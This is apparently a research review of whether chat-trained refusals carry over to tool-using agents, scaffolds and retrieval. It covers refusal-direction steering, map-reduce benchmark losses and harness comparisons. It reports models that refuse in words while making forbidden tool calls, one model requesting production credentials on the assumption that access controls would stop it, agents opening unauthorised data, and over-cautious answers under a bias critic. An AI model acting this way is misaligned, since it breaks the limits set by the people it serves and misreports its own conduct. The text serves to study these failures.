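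This gap is hard to interpret because the two tests use different requests. xAI trains the model to refuse when a user clearly intends to break the law, and some AgentHarm tasks may fall outside that policy. xAI also ran an automated audit that used invented scenarios to press its models to cooperate with misuse, and the agentic scenarios did not consistently produce more cooperation than the chat ones. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 14% of the chat scenarios and 18% of the agentic ones, while the older Grok 4.1 cooperated in 33% and 24%.

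Grok's developer, which now publishes as SpaceXAI, reported in its August 2026 *Grok 4.6 Model Card* that the model complied with 0.93% of harmful requests in a test using prompts typical of consumer chat. The card states that the results also apply to Grok Build, the company's agent harness, but its section on refusals gives no separate figure for harmful tasks with tools. The studies below test whether chat results can stand in for agent results in this way.

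### The same request in chat and with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026) compares matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request has three versions: a plain chat prompt, an ordinary prompt with tools available, and an adversarially worded prompt with tools. The researchers also varied the phrasing and the system prompt, which produced 2,304 prompts. Half of these were harmful, giving 384 matched sets of harmful requests.

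Each domain has five tools, such as one for wire transfers and one for changing a student's grade. A simple program checks every tool call against a list of 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval. The models wrote the calls, but nothing executed them. The models also had no memory or planning loop, so the experiment covers a single step of an agent's work, and a scaffold that makes several model calls could behave differently.

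The main measure is conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

For Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the calculation for ordinary tool prompts goes as follows:

1. The model received 384 harmful requests in both versions.
2. In chat, it refused 75.3% of them, or about 289.
3. With tools, about 150 of those 289 led to an unsafe call.
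4. The conditioned divergence is 150/289, or about 52%.

The calculation excludes the roughly 95 requests that Qwen did not refuse in chat, so refusing rarely in chat does not by itself give a model a high or low score. The table below shows the results for all five models. Its last column is derived from the paper's published rates and does not appear in the paper.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe calls among requests not refused in chat |
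|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Qwen and Llama refuse almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence is more than twice Llama's. Refusal rates in chat are therefore a poor guide to how models compare when they have tools. Model size doesn't explain the differences either.

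All five models still made unsafe calls less often for requests they had refused in chat than for other requests. The difference was large for Llama (23% against 48%) and small for Qwen (52% against 62%). The tendency to refuse may partly carry over to tool calls, or the requests that a model refuses in chat may be the most blatant ones.

Conditioned divergence also counts changes in only one direction, so a divergence of 13% is not a net loss of 13 points in safety. Gemma failed to refuse 37% of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls for only 17% of them with tools. The lower rate doesn't mean that tools made Gemma safer, because a model that makes no call may still give a harmful answer in words or ask for a missing account number.

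Some of the low scores may occur because models rarely call tools, whether or not the request is harmful. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of harmless requests, whereas Llama did so for 83%.

Adversarial wording raised divergence in two models and made little difference in the others, so the failures also occur when no one is attacking the safeguards. Safety instructions in the system prompt reduced divergence in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. The company that builds a scaffold normally writes its system prompt, so this protection depends on that company as well as on alignment training.

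The experiment's biggest weakness is that the wording of the prompts changes when tools are added. The tool prompts name specific tools, while the chat prompts mention none. One of the ordinary tool prompts asks whether the client profile tool can help the user quietly see details outside their normal access. A model might treat this as a question about the tool, or assume from the tool's presence that somebody has authorised its use. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot attribute the failures to tool availability alone.

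A model that refuses a request once in chat also might not refuse it every time, so some of the divergence may be chance variation on borderline requests. Carelessness is a less likely explanation. A careless model could break the rule about approvals by accident, but the 20 rules together flagged only 1.4–3.4% of runs with harmless requests.

All five models are fairly small or old by the standards of late 2026, and their developers may have done little alignment training for tool use. The results are good evidence that refusals learned in chat can fail to stop tool calls, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in the best current models.

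### The refusal direction

The same researchers looked inside the models for a cause. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, x. The researchers took this list at the last token before the reply and averaged it over harmful chat prompts (μ_harmful) and over harmless ones (μ_harmless). The refusal direction r is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

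r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The refusal activation of a new prompt is r · x, which measures how far the prompt's representation x lies along the refusal direction r. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing such a direction suppressed refusals in chat models, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

In four of the five models, the refusal activation was lower on average when tools were available. Llama showed no clear change. In all five, a lower activation predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. This means that if you pick at random one prompt that led to an unsafe call and one that did not, the first has the lower activation 76–86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

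To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset the activation for each tool prompt to its value in the matching chat prompt and ran the model again. In Qwen, this prevented 24% of the unsafe calls, with the model making no call in 15% of cases and a safe one in 9%. The reset prevented 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls to begin with, and nearly all its improvement came from making no call. When the models still made a call after the reset, it was unsafe 80–96% of the time.

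Strengthening the signal further had a similar effect. At the highest setting that still produced coherent text, Qwen made unsafe calls on 24% of harmful prompts, down from 54%, but its tool use on harmless prompts also fell, from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, a setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed about nine in ten harmless ones. In Mistral, a weaker setting reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use.

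The direction therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts. A monitor could use it to flag risky calls, but it is too imprecise to be the main safeguard.

The name "refusal direction" may also be misleading for Qwen and Gemma. Removing the direction made Command R refuse less often in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. In those two models, the direction may reflect how harmful a request looks more than the decision to refuse. Llama's results need particular caution because its unsafe-call rate was 29% in the main test but 45–61% in the intervention experiments, while the other models' rates were much more stable.

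One result partly supports the shared-weights argument. When the researchers recalculated the direction from tool prompts, it pointed much the same way as the chat direction in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. These models seem to use a similar internal signal in both settings, but the signal is weaker when tools are available. In Command R and Llama, the two directions were much less alike.

### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

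A model sometimes refuses a request and carries it out in the same turn. This happened with about a third of the harmful calls in *Before Retrieval Begins*. In an example from *Behavior Beyond Text*, a user asks Gemma for a patient's full record without submitting an access request. Gemma replies that it cannot do this and that doing so would probably violate privacy law. In the same turn, it calls the records tool with an invented patient number and requests protected health information.

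In another transcript, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a tool call and would not execute it, but its output contained the complete call. This looks more like incompetence with tools than a failure of the disposition to refuse, and better training in tool use might fix it.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured this kind of contradiction in six frontier models from around the start of 2026. The models had simulated tools in six fields, including finance, law and infrastructure. For each exchange, the researchers recorded whether the model attempted a forbidden call and whether its final message refused. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used adversarial prompts, so most of the results concern models under attack.

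The results depended heavily on the model and the system prompt. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those exchanges, or 79%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. When the system prompt stressed safety, the rates ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

Cartagena and Teixeira did not run the same requests in a plain chat, so these percentages don't measure conditioned divergence or show whether a model would have refused there. The models also made their calls before writing the final message, so a model could fetch private records, identify them as private and then decline to pass them on. That is better than handing them over, but in a real system the forbidden query would already have gone through.

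Claude's good results came mostly from not using tools. With a neutral system prompt, it attempted no forbidden call in 80% of exchanges, compared with 21–33% for the other five models. But it made no tool call of any kind in 74% of exchanges. In exchanges with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

Cartagena and Teixeira conclude from this that the models are similarly unsafe once they start using tools. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude. When a request should be refused outright, the right response is usually to make no call, so looking only at exchanges with calls leaves out most of the cases Claude handled correctly.

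The study also helps with the wording problem in *Behavior Beyond Text*. Half of the study's prompts named a tool, and the other half only described what the user wanted. Only GPT-5.2 showed a significant difference, and its rate of forbidden calls was about 10 points higher when the prompt named a tool. So naming the tools probably doesn't explain most of the failures in the matched experiment either, although that experiment used different models.

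Claude's written reasoning suggests that a refusal may also fail when a model with tools assumes that another system will stop anything improper. In one run, Claude recognised an adversarial prompt as manipulation and decided to follow good security practice. It then requested four production credentials, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The controls did block the requests, but Claude had no way of knowing that they would. In chat, by contrast, the model is usually the last check before a user sees an answer.

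A rough keyword classifier labelled 87% of Claude's failures as cases of recognising a risk and then acting anyway. The researchers treat this figure as exploratory because nobody checked the classifier's reliability.

One suggestion is that models produce text and select tools through partly separate internal processes, and that alignment training has mainly shaped how they produce text. Those who suggest this offer only behavioral evidence. The refusal-direction experiments fit the idea better for Command R and Llama than for the other three models, in which the chat signal seems to be present but weaker.

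### When the harm is only in the answer

A tool can also weaken refusals when it is unrelated to the harmful act. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models that accept both images and text. A typical request shows a picture of a pickpocket and asks how to do the same. The tools let the model zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code on it. With or without tools, the harm lies in a written answer, so a difference in refusals does not come from comparing words with actions.

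When the models had tools, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose for every model on all three benchmarks. The increase was 2.3 to 5.2 points for the proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reached 12.6 points for the open model GLM-5V-Turbo.

These effects are much smaller than most of the divergence rates in *Behavior Beyond Text*, partly because the measures differ. The 5.7 points are a net change, so requests that a model refused only with tools cancel out some of those it refused only without them, which doesn't happen with conditioned divergence.

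This study also controls better for wording. Takehi and colleagues repeated the test on the five proprietary models with minimal instructions instead of structured ones. Tools raised failures by 3.8 points with the minimal instructions and 4.2 points with the structured ones, while changing the instructions alone changed failures by at most half a point. The results were almost the same when the zoom tool secretly returned the original image, so the content of the zoomed images was not the main cause.

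One possible explanation is that the harmful request influences the model less as tool results accumulate. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no calls and became more common as it made more. This is only a correlation, because the models chose how many calls to make, and a model already inclined to help may make more calls to examine the image closely.

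Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer was a better test. This lowered the failure rate for every model, by 7.6% on average, which suggests that distance from the request is part of the problem. The result is also some evidence against the hope that a scaffold keeps reactivating a model's recognition of harm by starting a new turn after each tool result.

The first words of an answer may matter too. When a model refused both with and without tools, its answer with tools began by describing the image 52% of the time, while its answer without tools usually began with a direct refusal. If refusals depend heavily on the opening words, as Qi and colleagues found in older models, a habit of reporting observations first could make refusals less reliable. But all of these answers ended in a refusal, so a model can still refuse after starting with a description.

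Among Google's models, Gemini 3 Flash showed the largest increase in failures to refuse, from 33% of requests in its ordinary form to 48% in Agentic Vision, a tool-using version that Google built itself. The researchers could not control the tools in Agentic Vision, so the cause of the increase is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that the problem is not limited to scaffolds built by outsiders.

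### Teaching refusals without tools

The most direct evidence that a refusal learned in chat also stops a tool call comes from a training experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins*. The paper gave seven small open models a web address, a tool to fetch the page, and a harmful task to carry out with the page's contents. For comparison, it also asked the models to summarise the same page.

Six of the models fetched the page for 44–90% of the harmful requests, and the seventh, Mistral-7B, did so for 8%. All seven fetched it for at least 95% of the harmless requests. Three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, fetched it for 21–44% of the harmful requests and 93–99% of the harmless ones. All ten models were therefore less likely to call the tool when the request was harmful, although most of the open models still often did.

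Not calling the tool doesn't always prevent harm. Mistral-7B rarely fetched the page but often answered the harmful request without it, so 67% of its responses were harmful overall. Counting only tool calls would have made it seem the safest of the seven models.

The researchers also changed parts of each request to see what the decision to call a tool depends on. Replacing the harmful operation with a neutral one such as "describe" changed the rate of calls by 19 points on average, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. Some replacements made the requests less natural, so the exact numbers are not very informative. But if models rely mainly on what the user asks them to do, the collections agent may not refuse a harmful call, because its customer never asks for anything harmful.

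The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. The training data contained no tools, and none of its harmful requests appeared in the test. The rate of harmful calls fell most in Mistral Nemo, by 61.5 percentage points. It fell by 54.8 points in Hermes 3 and 19.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B. These three models still fetched the page for 95–99% of the harmless requests, so they had not stopped using the tool altogether.

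Training on text alone changed how the models used a tool, even for harmful requests they had not seen in training, as the shared-weights argument predicts. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of refusal rates, because the researchers changed the training and measured the effect. But all three models still made some harmful calls. The test was also fairly easy, since the user stated the harmful purpose openly and the tool only read a page. Results might differ for a tool that sends money, and summarising a page is a narrow test of whether the models still use tools for harmless requests.

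The training caused problems in the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its harmless calls also fell to 81%. Qwen2.5-7B began to repeat fragments of tool calls, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. The researchers used one recipe and one training run per model, so better settings might have avoided some of these problems. Training on agent tasks would be more direct, but text-only training can evidently help. A developer would still have to test the trained model with tools, because the recipe had its best result in Mistral Nemo but made its smaller relative, Mistral-7B, useless for fetching pages.

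## How the structure of a scaffold changes measured safety

Many scaffolds call the model several times for one request, and the scaffold's design determines what each call includes. The design could therefore change a model's behavior even if the model has no tool that acts on the world. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models' answers to the same questions when asked directly and through three scaffolds, analysing 60,112 answers in total. The study first appeared in March 2026, and an October revision corrected several figures. Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, but the final analysis departs from that plan in places.

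### ReAct, multi-agent and map-reduce

In the baseline condition, the model receives the question with standard instructions and answers it in one call. Each scaffold adds something to this.

The ReAct scaffold prompts the model to write a thought, choose an action and read the result. The model can use a calculator, a text search over the prompt and a scratchpad. If it uses one, the scaffold adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, for up to five rounds. Otherwise, the model's first reply is final.

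In the multi-agent scaffold, the model first answers as usual. A second call instructs the same model to act as a critic and look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first agent may then revise its answer once.

Map-reduce divides the question up:

1. One call breaks the question into sub-questions.
2. A separate "worker" call answers each sub-question without seeing the original question.
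3. A final call, the reducer, receives the workers' answers together with the original question and writes the final answer.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ uses short passages that could lead a model to guess based on stereotypes, and TruthfulQA uses questions about common misconceptions. A set of opinion questions from Anthropic tests sycophancy, defined here as siding with views the user has just expressed. These three are multiple-choice, so a program can read off the chosen letter. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test refusals, with 375 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse. A language model judges those responses.

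### What the averages hide

Across all four benchmarks, models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% in map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance that differences under 2 points were too small to matter, and the differences for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold fell within that margin even after allowing for sampling error. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

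The results for each benchmark are much less uniform:

| Benchmark | Safe when asked directly | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench (refusals) | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The last three columns give changes in percentage points. Only four of these twelve changes individually meet the 2-point standard. The multi-agent scaffold looks equivalent to direct prompting partly because its loss on BBQ and its gains elsewhere nearly cancel out. A different mix of benchmarks could have given a quite different average.

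The models probably scored lower on BBQ in the multi-agent scaffold because they became too cautious. Some BBQ passages leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown", while others state the answer. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the first kind but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the second. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that the models became more prejudiced.

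This explanation is supported by a separate experiment in which Gringras changed only the prompt wording in a chain of four model calls. Neutral wording changed BBQ accuracy by at most 4 points in any model. Insistent instructions to check for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 in Mistral Large 2. On passages that stated the answer, "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The models' disposition to avoid bias had carried over to the scaffold, and the scaffold's prompts made it too strong.

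An improved refusal score can also mislead, because three quarters of the prompts are harmless and a model can score better while refusing fewer harmful requests. Map-reduce improved the score mainly because some models refused fewer harmless prompts. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 37.1% of them instead of 57.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the harmful prompts, 83.2% instead of 94.4%, or about 14 fewer out of 125. That drop is the closest this study comes to showing that refusals fail to carry over to a scaffold, because Llama 4 reliably refused the same prompts when asked directly.

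### One question through map-reduce

In an invented question in the style of BBQ, a 24-year-old and a 67-year-old are waiting to enrol in a computer course. Who has trouble with computers? The options are (A) the 24-year-old, (B) the 67-year-old and (C) cannot be determined. C is correct because the passage doesn't say.

In map-reduce, the first call might produce two sub-questions: "What does the passage say about each person?" and "Who is more likely to have trouble with computers, someone aged 24 or someone aged 67?" The second worker receives neither the passage nor option C, so it answers a general question about age and technology, to which "the 67-year-old" is a reasonable answer. The reducer still has option C, but it also has the second worker's confident answer, which matches option B.

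Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found answer options in 75 of the 150 prompts to the first call, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts to workers. To test whether this loss mattered, Gringras reran 200 questions with the options added to every worker's prompt. The share of the map-reduce loss that this recovered is:

recovery = (safe answers with options restored − safe answers in map-reduce) ÷ (safe answers when asked directly − safe answers in map-reduce)

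Recovery for Opus 4.6 was (186 − 157) ÷ (189 − 157), or about 91%. It was 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. Losing the options therefore seems to explain much of the decline in most models, but not all of it. The new worker prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped by itself. The workers still did not receive the original question.

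Longer reasoning does not explain the lower scores, since five models' scores changed by only −0.4 to +5.5 points when they reasoned at length with the question intact. Dividing a task among workers isn't necessarily harmful either. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points in Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 in a LangChain version whose workers also saw the original question. The sample is small, but it suggests that designers can avoid most of the damage by giving workers more context.

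The same thing could happen to the collections agent. A scaffold might ask one worker to draft a two-line payment request in the finance director's style, without showing it the invoice or the clerk's message. A worker with a good disposition against fraud could then write the request because it had no way to tell that it was fraudulent. That would not count as a failure of carry-over in the worker. The calls that divide the task and assemble the result have access to the whole plan, so any objection would have to come from them.

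### The effect of question format

Gringras also tested format without dividing up the questions. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once with answer options and once without.

| Benchmark | Safe or correct, multiple-choice | Safe or correct, open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
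| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, a general knowledge test (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, format alone changed the score by about 5 to 20 points. The large effect on sycophancy may occur because a multiple-choice question displays the agreeable answer, whereas an open question leaves the model to write its own. The effect also varies by model, from 2.9 points in GPT-5.2 to 32.9 in Opus.

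Some of the difference may come from scoring, because a program reads the multiple-choice letters while a language model judges the open answers. The judge could be lenient on particular benchmarks, though it isn't lenient on all of them, since open-ended scores were lower on MMLU. Having people re-score the answers without knowing their source would be a better check.

The BBQ figure shows how fragile such measurements are. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's account of the earlier version, reported a difference of 16.2 points instead of 4.8. The open-ended score was 99.2% both times, but the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%, a correction larger than the average effect of map-reduce.

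Removing the answer options raised safety scores in the format experiment, but map-reduce also removes them and lowers the scores. In the format experiment, the model still had the full question and could answer in its own words. In map-reduce, the workers answer fragments of the question, and the reducer turns their answers back into a letter. The loss of context and the conversion back to multiple choice probably both contribute to the lower scores, but Gringras could not separate their effects.

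### Opposite effects on sycophancy

The map-reduce scaffold barely changed the models' average resistance to sycophancy, from 33.8% to 34.2%. But on the same questions, Opus 4.6 fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. A company choosing a scaffold therefore can't use the average to tell how it affects either model.

The cause may be what each model puts in its sub-questions. Gringras searched them for the user's politics, values and stated opinions, and found at least one of these in half of Opus's sets of sub-questions and a quarter of Llama's. Opus resisted the user's view 46.0% of the time when the sub-questions left out these details and 18.7% when they included them. Llama's figures were 35.8% and 12.4%. A worker that isn't given the user's views can't flatter the user, so a scaffold might make Llama look less sycophantic without changing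 its disposition.

This is only a correlation, which Gringras looked for after seeing the results. The questions that led a model to repeat the user's opinions may have been the ones most likely to produce flattery anyway.

Opus's decline is also weak evidence that alignment training failed to carry over, because Opus gave in to the user about half the time when asked directly.

### How far this bears on carry-over

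The results are mildly encouraging for scaffolds that keep the question intact. Most of the trained behavior survived ReAct and the multi-agent critic, and the largest loss under the multi-agent critic came from excessive caution. But ReAct was an easy test, because only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with step-by-step records included a tool call. In the other three quarters, the model answered once under a longer prompt, much as it would in chat.

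None of the scaffolds let a model send an email, move money or change a file, so the study provides little evidence on whether a disposition shown in answers also governs actions. Doing well on TruthfulQA requires knowledge as well as honesty, so the 19-point drop on that benchmark could be a loss of competence. In map-reduce, the scoring program also counted 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers as unsafe because it could not read them. Leaving out unreadable answers reduces Opus's decline on these benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

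Gringras also discloses a conflict of interest, since Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was one of the six models tested. Without Opus, the average loss from map-reduce is still 5.6 points, so the main result does not depend on including Opus. Opus also lost more points in map-reduce than any other model, which would be unlikely if the software strongly favoured it. Its role in building the software could still have subtler effects, for example through how the software formats prompts or extracts answers. Gringras has called for a replication using software built with a different model, but nobody appears to have published one.

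### Scaffold comparisons that measure actions

Several studies from 2026 compare agent harnesses by the agents' actions. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 210 legitimate tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare, in environments that also contained records and tools the agents were not authorised to use. Hidden logs recorded all tool calls, data access and messages between agents. The overall score multiplies task performance by how well the agent kept within its limits, so an agent can't make up for violations by finishing the task.

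Violations accumulated as runs grew longer. Most involved accessing unauthorised data or passing information to the wrong agent, and using several agents created more opportunities for both. Gringras's multi-agent scaffold could not have revealed this, because its critic only reviewed an answer. But an agent can also open the wrong record by mistake, so not all of these violations reflect a flawed disposition.

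*HarnessRisk* (2026) found that attacks on the same model could succeed more than four times as often in one harness as in another. Which model looked safest also depended on the harness, with GLM-5.2 doing best in Nanobot and MiniMax M3 doing best in OpenClaw and Hermes. Agents often completed their tasks while behaving unsafely, so general incompetence is unlikely to explain the unsafe behavior. However, the paper measured resistance to attack, not conduct in ordinary use.

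Other comparisons change the model along with the scaffold. In *HarnessSafe* (2026), Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi Code ran Kimi K3, so a difference between those two could come from either the model or the scaffold. A second experiment changed only the model within Claude Code. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 25% against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so the model still matters a great deal when the scaffold stays the same.

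*ANCHOR* (2026) tested command-line agents on tasks involving real-world harm. When the researchers repeated the test in OpenClaw, none of the six models refused any task. That is alarming, but we need to know how often the same models refuse the same tasks in chat to judge whether alignment training carries over from chat to agents.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found clearly different risks when the same model, Kimi-K2.5, ran in OpenClaw and in a variant called KimiClaw. It attributes such differences to tool access, how long the agent can run, how the scaffold stores its state and what controls apply during a run. Several of these factors affect what an agent can do, whatever its dispositions. To isolate the effect of structure on disposition, researchers would need to give each scaffold the same tools and permissions, count attempts as well as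 successes, and put the same requests to the model in chat.

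## Abilities supplied by outside tools

A tool can give a system an ability that the model's weights lack, whereas a scaffold such as map-reduce only rearranges the model's own work. If the tool came out after the model's release, alignment training never covered its use. The model still writes every call to the tool, so its dispositions may govern what the system does, but only if it can tell harmful uses of the tool from harmless ones.

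### What the model still decides

A calculator does arithmetic that the model could do itself, but more slowly and with more mistakes, and it probably helped Toolformer beat a much larger model at mathematics. Search and retrieval tools supply facts that the weights lack, such as today's exchange rate or the contents of a company's files. Other tools, such as a program that predicts how a molecule behaves or a robot that runs experiments, do expert work that the language model could not do at all.

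In a typical agent loop, the model makes these decisions:

| Tool | Whether to call it | What to send | What to do with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Add up the invoices itself or hand over the sum | The numbers and the operation | Use the total, or notice that it looks wrong |
| Search or retrieval | Answer from memory or look it up | The search terms | Choose which pages to rely on, and whether to answer at all |
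| Expert program or laboratory equipment | Request the prediction or experiment, or decline | The molecule to assess or the steps to run | Act on a result that it may be unable to check |

Each decision can go wrong separately. For example, a model might search for something harmful and then give a safe answer, so *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) scores the safety of search queries and answers separately. The builder of a system can also take some of these decisions away from the model. In many retrieval systems, another program searches with the user's words and adds the documents it finds to the prompt, so the model decides only what to do with them.

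Alignment training may still govern abilities supplied by outside tools, because the model decides when and how to use them. For example, a voice-cloning program will not telephone a debtor's clerk unless an AI collections agent requests the call and supplies the words. An agent with a general disposition against fraud will not make that request, however convincing the voice would be, so developers would not have to train the model on every new tool. This assumes that the disposition affects tool calls at all, and models sometimes refuse a request in words but make the harmful tool call anyway.

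The main objection is that a disposition against harm only works if the model recognizes the harm. The agent can see that imitating the finance director is fraud without knowing any acoustics. But a chemistry program may take one line of notation and return another, and a model that knows little chemistry can't tell whether the result is a medicine or a poison. Even with excellent values, it could pass on something dangerous. That would strictly be a lack of competence rather than a failure of alignment training to carry over, but the harm would be the same.

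A cautious model could ask a person about any result it does not understand, which only requires it to recognize that it lacks the relevant knowledge. The tool's answer can also supply that knowledge, which may be why the 2023 system with laboratory robots refused some dangerous requests only after a web search.

### A culture in the wrong fridge

Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, tests models on tasks in which the instruction itself is innocent. In one of them, the model runs a robot arm in a laboratory, and a colleague tells it that anything that needs to be kept cold goes in the fridge. A good run might go like this:

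1. The model sees several vessels on the bench, each with a tracking number.
2. It calls a lookup tool, which returns the laboratory's record for each vessel.
3. One record identifies a *Salmonella* culture. The culture needs to stay cold, but this fridge is for reagents.
4. The model leaves the culture where it is and tells a person.

In the control version, the vessel holds sterile medium instead, and the model should finish the job. The instruction is the same in both versions, so the request alone doesn't determine the right action. The task doesn't require expert knowledge, because the record names the bacterium.

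Alt ran each of six models ten times on each task. In one version, a chat prompt described the scene, included the records and asked what an imagined robot should do. The models chose to put the culture in the fridge in 11 of 60 attempts. When they controlled a simulated arm, they did so in 30 of 60. These counts include attempts in which a model first declined but gave way after the operator insisted without adding any new information about the hazard.

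Across all eleven tasks, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The three open-weight models account for the whole increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while the two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting.

Failure to recognize the hazard explains only some of these results. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. Recognition was worse when the model worked step by step in a control loop, where it never mentioned the hazard in 32% of unsafe episodes, compared with 3% when it gave a single answer. However, the program that looked for these mentions had less text to search in the loop. The lookup tool probably did not cause the increase in unsafe actions, since they increased at least as much in the household tasks, where the model had no laboratory records to consult.

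### Harmless documents and harmful answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds text related to a user's question and adds it to the prompt. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether RAG with harmless documents makes models safer, using 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models. For each question, a search program picked five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and the prompt limited the model to answering from those.

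Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with the documents, mostly for the worse. The unsafe answers of Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful documents can't explain most of this, because only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained harmful answers, according to two models that checked them. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for some of the models:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
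|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Gemma seems to become slightly safer with safe documents, but it was bad at using them. When the retrieved text contained the answer to a harmless question, Gemma answered correctly only 42.5% of the time and refused 22.2% of the time. Claude was the best of the eleven models at this task and still gave few unsafe answers, so a model can be both good at using documents and safe.

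An and colleagues read some of the cases in which safe documents led to unsafe answers. Sometimes the model repurposed what it had read, as when it turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. Other times it added harmful material from its own knowledge, even though it was told to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training does not prepare a model for summarizing sources, which would make this a case of mismatched generalization. But their definition of unsafe answers includes tailored financial advice and unlicensed legal advice, so some of the increase is not very alarming.

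Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, varied both the page and the way it reached the model. A judge model scored the answers of eight open-weight models from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). The average scores were:

| What the model received | Harm score |
|---|---|
| The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| An unrelated page, which it fetched with a tool | 1.72 |
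| A relevant page that opposed the harmful behavior, which it fetched with a tool | 2.25 |
| Relevant pages of all kinds, which it fetched before it saw the harmful request | 2.44 |
| The same pages, pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| The same pages, which it fetched after it saw the harmful request | 2.66 |

Relevant pages weakened refusals even when they consisted of warnings, while unrelated pages did not, so the extra text alone is not the problem. In one case, a page about evacuating a building led a model to write a bomb threat it had otherwise refused to write. The harmful details in such answers were often missing from the page, and when the researchers masked the topic's keywords, the model refused again. Retrieval here seems to have brought out knowledge already in the weights, although its purpose is to supply facts from outside.

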